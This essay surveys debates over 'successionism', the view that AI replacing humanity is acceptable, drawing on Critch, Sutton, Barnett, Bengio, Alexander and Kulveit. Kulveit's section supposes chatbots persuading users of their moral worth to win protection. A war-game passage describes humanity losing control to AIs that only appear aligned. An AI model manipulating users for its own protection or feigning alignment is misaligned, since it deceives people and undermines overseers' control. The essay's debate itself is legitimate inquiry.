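The e/acc movement's website went further than its founder's remark about the biological substrate, professing no affinity "for biological humans or even the human mind structure". But not all of the movement's supporters write this way. Lovely's summary, *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, suggests that e/acc's most famous proponent may be the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who promises that AI will improve everything people care about. Andreessen seems to care about human survival, since he has called deaths that faster AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

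None of these people clearly meets Critch's definition of a successionist, which requires foreseeing human extinction within our lifetimes. Page's reported remarks give no date. Sutton accepts extinction, but in the statements above he does not predict when it will come. The e/acc website expresses indifference to biological humans but does not predict their extinction.

Critch turned attention from these public figures to ordinary developers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had already mentioned a wider group in autumn 2023, when he told Lovely that "a small minority" wanted AI systems smarter than people and independent of them. Critch gave a percentage for one profession and stated what would count as holding the view.

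Critch also listed motives that have little to do with philosophy, such as egoism and shortsightedness. Page and Sutton gave reasons that an opponent could try to refute, but refuting them would not change what egoists and shortsighted developers do, because they don't need such reasons.

Critch probably coined "successionism", or at least his readers treated the word as his. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* called it "a valuable new word", and a later opponent of the idea credited him with naming it. Someone else could still have used the word earlier, since Sutton had already spoken of "succession" and only the "-ism" was new.

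### The case for accepting succession

Sutton regards advanced AI as humanity's offspring. On this view, people should not think they have failed if their machines outdo them, just as parents do not usually think so when their children outdo them. He told Lovely that biological extinction is "not the point", because human understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

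Utilitarians make another argument, which doesn't depend on a family tie between people and AIs. They hold that well-being matters equally whoever has it, so they have no basic reason to prefer a person to an AI that could have equally good experiences. Some who reason this way also expect people and AIs to trade peacefully, and think a flourishing AI civilization could be worth pursuing even if humans lost much of their power.

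Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the automation company Mechanize, applied this reasoning to delaying AI. In *The standard case for delaying AI* he argued that effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, usually present the case for delay as impartial, though it rests on "an implicit speciesist assumption" that gives priority to the human species as a category. He allowed that a coherent impartial argument for delay was possible, but said the usual argument does not rely on the premises an impartial one would need.

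Barnett calls human extinction a devastating tragedy but denies that it would be astronomically bad. An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. If delaying AI for a year lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save, on average, eight million of the eight billion people now alive. But if AI-driven medicine would have saved 15 million people by arriving a year sooner, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, counting only people now alive.

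If humanity survives, a quadrillion more people could live in the future. Counting them makes a tenth of a percentage point worth a trillion lives, so the 15 million hardly matter. This is why extinction looks astronomically bad. But if AIs would fill that future with equally good lives in humanity's place, the quadrillion good lives exist either way, and the first calculation applies again.

The result is very sensitive to how good the AIs' lives would be. If they were worth even 1% less than the human lives they replaced, the delay would be worth ten billion lives and would easily be the better choice. If they were worth 1% more, human extinction would count as a gain. Barnett's position therefore holds only if the two kinds of life are almost equal in value, or if it is too uncertain which is worth more. The second is more plausible, since nobody knows whether such AIs would have experiences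 at all.

Barnett values human and artificial lives impartially, but that alone does not make him a successionist in Critch's sense. He calls extinction a devastating tragedy, so opponents who describe him as wanting humanity gone get his view wrong, although the statement does not prove that he would refuse extinction whatever the benefits.

### Law, conditions and loyalty

When told of Page's accusation of speciesism, Bengio said that Sutton had made the same arguments and that they gave him "the creeps". He proposed making it a crime to create, or work toward creating, AI systems that could overpower people and that have their own self-interest by design. In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, the transcript of his conversation with Lovely, he compared building such systems to cloning humans, which governments prohibit.

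His proposal would leave people free to praise succession. It would also leave most AI development legal, because it covers only systems that someone deliberately gives interests of their own. Bengio worried that even if researchers learned to build safe AI, someone could deliberately use the same methods to build unsafe AI. He did not know whether this would lead to extinction, but thought it too risky to try.

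Such a law would not prevent industrial dehumanization, the future that most worries Critch, because obedient machines with no self-interest could bring it about.

Alexander was less hostile to succession in principle. He imagined a future in which humans stay on Earth or die out, while AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art, pursue science and philosophy, argue about politics and remember humans fondly. He contrasted this with a machine that has no experiences and no interest in anything but paperclips, and that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into them. He could see himself siding with Page in the first case and with Musk in the second.

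For Alexander, the two futures differ in what the successors are like. He thought that a universe permanently without consciousness might be a total loss, and noted that existing AI has nothing resembling the brain waves that accompany human consciousness. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were distinct individuals, but he was unsure whether many copies of one model would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He also wanted art, philosophy and curiosity to survive. Any capable machine would study physics if physics helped it reach its goal, but music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and training an AI ruthlessly for one goal could eliminate it.

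Alexander did not expect people to escape the choice by merging with AI. He observed that surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. In chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the human no longer adds anything. He expected any similar period for cyborgs to end before a real merger was technologically possible.

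Alexander still had an objection to being replaced by AIs that met all his conditions. He imagined a fleet of advanced aliens, conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. If people found a clever way to defeat the aliens, he bet that even Page would want to use it. He did not think this was bigotry, just as it would not have been racist for Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out. He based his objection on the rights to life, liberty and property, and said he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace people by force.

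Sutton could answer that the aliens are strangers and AI is humanity's child. But that reply makes kinship a reason to favor one kind of mind over another, so it would also allow people to favor humans for being family. A strict utilitarian avoids this difficulty but has to treat the aliens and the AIs alike, and would let the fleet win if the aliens' future looked better than ours.

Critch's charge that sacrificing humanity is needlessly disloyal appeals to family loyalty, but it also depends on his belief that people can develop AI and survive. Someone convinced that extinction is coming anyway would not accept that the sacrifice is needless, though giving up on others while they still have a chance of surviving could also be disloyal.

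*Why I am not a successionist* relies on a similar loyalty but concedes more to supporters of succession. It grants that utilitarianism implies people should be content to let an AI replace them if it really maximized value, and that a definition of value requiring biological humans would be hard to justify. It objects to succession because of "a preference toward my own kind", like preferring one's relatives to random people with similar traits.

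This answers the charge of inconsistency, because people can care more about their own without believing that others matter less in themselves. It is more persuasive about people alive today than about distant generations. One LessWrong commenter felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs, and expected those humans' values to be no closer than the AIs' to the commenter's own.

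### Whether ordinary morality already leads there

Some LessWrong readers argued that the principles held by opponents of succession would lead to it anyway. One opponent had written that people may defend their place in the universe and pursue their own goals without an objective justification. A commenter replied that AI developers and the AIs themselves could claim the same right. If everyone followed this rule, the developers would build powerful AI because they wanted to, and the AI would take over for the same reason.

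The commenter added that a ban on aggression might not prevent this, because people could lose power gradually without anyone violating their property rights. This is a good objection to defending humanity by self-assertion alone. It is weaker against Alexander, who appeals to rights that the AIs would also have to respect, but even those rights would not guarantee people an income or a say in government.

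The same opponent had compared successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied. People who love the forest cannot list everything good about it, so a replacement that improves every listed quality may still lose what mattered. Several readers thought the comparison was unfair. One described a better forest, with living trees as tall as redwoods, natural handholds for climbing, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, and said they would gladly see it replace many poorer forests.

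The reader's forest is appealing partly because people would still be there to enjoy it and could object if something went wrong. If AI replaces everyone, no people will be left to notice what the designers forgot. Someone who likes the idea of a successor civilization therefore has a reason to wait before making the replacement irreversible, though not necessarily to refuse it forever.

### Kulveit's explanation

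In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asked why such ideas spread, whether or not they are true. He started from the discomfort of people who know the arguments that AI could end humanity but are helping to speed up its development. Most people want to see themselves as good. Builders of AI may also dread extinction, feel sad about becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side, and believe from long experience that technology makes life better.

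These feelings and beliefs conflict, and Kulveit argued that people will adopt and pass on whatever stories relieve the tension. If humanity's replacement is noble or inevitable, the person building the replacement is a hero, or at least not a villain. He thought people would assemble such stories from familiar ideas, including humanity's wickedness, the moral claims of AIs and the supposed direction of history. Chatbots might also spread milder versions, because a chatbot that persuades users of its moral worth may win their protection.

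Kulveit added a different kind of explanation, a wish for relief from tension, which is not among Critch's six attitudes. His explanation also gives a reason to expect more successionists as AI advances, because he thought the tension would be strongest among people close to AGI, both in time and in their social circles.

The explanation fits the earliest people to hold this view less well. Page and Sutton expressed their views in 2015, when, by Bengio's rough guess, about 0.1% of machine learning researchers paid attention to extinction risk. Both men knew the argument, but few of their colleagues could have been distressed by it. One commenter doubted that the typical successionist ever feels the fear or sadness Kulveit described, and thought most never seriously consider the downsides because they assume that progress is good.

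Another commenter objected that people could explain almost any belief this way. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, has suggested that people worry about AI extinction partly because they enjoy knowing a very important secret. That may be true of some people who hold the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it does not help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and because almost no philosophers endorse the forms he had in mind. In his view, questions about ultimate value are so hard that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any answer, and they tend to choose reasons that suit what they already believe. This is a fair warning, but it also applies to people who want humanity to survive, since they too would like philosophy to support their view.

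### Whether to shame developers

Kulveit's readers then disagreed over what to do about such people. One wanted to turn public anger against AI and those promoting superintelligence, and expected humanity to survive mainly in worlds where this happened. Another wrote slogans, including "AI replacement betrays humanity", but regretted having "manufactured ammunition" for a fight between AI safety advocates and accelerationists. A third warned that catchy phrases polarize people, and preferred quietly building institutions that keep everyone safe.

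Critch's figures weaken the case for stigmatizing developers as successionists. Even if 10% of them are okay with causing extinction, the accusation would be wrong about the other 90%. A campaigner could still blame the majority for risking other people's lives, but that accusation would need different evidence.

In *AI #92*, his newsletter of November 28, 2024, Mowshowitz described a conference meant to bring people worried about AI together with others, including e/acc supporters. He had hoped to hear the opinions that make him "want to yell and throw things", but did not. One participant whose online posts he found maddening turned out to be "totally reasonable" in person. People who attend a friendly conference are probably more agreeable than those who stay away, but some of the most alarming talk may come from people who sound much worse online than they are.

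Shaming people would also make them less willing to say what they think. Critch learned of the attitude from colleagues, who might not have told him about it if they had expected public disgrace. Bengio's proposal has an advantage here because it would punish people for building a certain kind of machine, not for admitting that they would like one.

### What others took from Critch

The clearest evidence of Critch's influence is that an opponent on LessWrong credited him with naming successionism. The same writer then used the word more broadly, for two ideas that don't require extinction within our lifetimes. "Control successionism" meant letting AIs steer the future, and "experiential successionism" meant the view that a universe containing only AIs could have moral worth and might even be better than a human one.

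On this broader usage, someone can be a kind of successionist while hoping that everyone lives. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think about moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response, but only after the AIs were aligned, coherent and well tested. Critch's narrower definition would exclude this proposal, which is about who should decide.

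Kulveit used "successionism" in his title without crediting Critch. The two belong to the same small field, so he may well have picked up the word from Critch's essay or from people who had read it. Alexander's essay and Bengio's conversation with Lovely came before Critch's estimate, so neither drew on it. Bengio made a similar observation in a later CNBC interview, saying, as Futurism reported, that a tech "fringe" wants AI to replace humans.

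LessWrong lists three items that link to Critch's essay. One is a post about technologies for sharing knowledge between people and organizations, whose author developed Critch's economic argument about industrial dehumanization. The author tentatively concluded that such technologies would reduce the danger, because an economy that serves people is more complex than one that serves only machines and needs more shared knowledge.

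The other works that link to the essay are Mowshowitz's *AI #92* and a March 2025 interview with Duvenaud on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. The links show that the essay had reached both, but not that Mowshowitz or Duvenaud accepted Critch's estimate or changed their minds because of it.

*AI #92* also describes a war game that suggests how humanity could lose control even if nobody wanted AI to replace it. Mowshowitz played OpenAI, and Kulveit played the AIs. Mowshowitz concluded that leaders would hand their decisions to AI systems that merely appeared helpful and aligned, because each would expect to lose if rivals did so first.

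Other writers adopted Critch's term more than his estimates of how many people hold the view. Kulveit gave no estimate, and the opponent who credited Critch with the term wrote only that successionists still seem few, though their influence seems to be growing.
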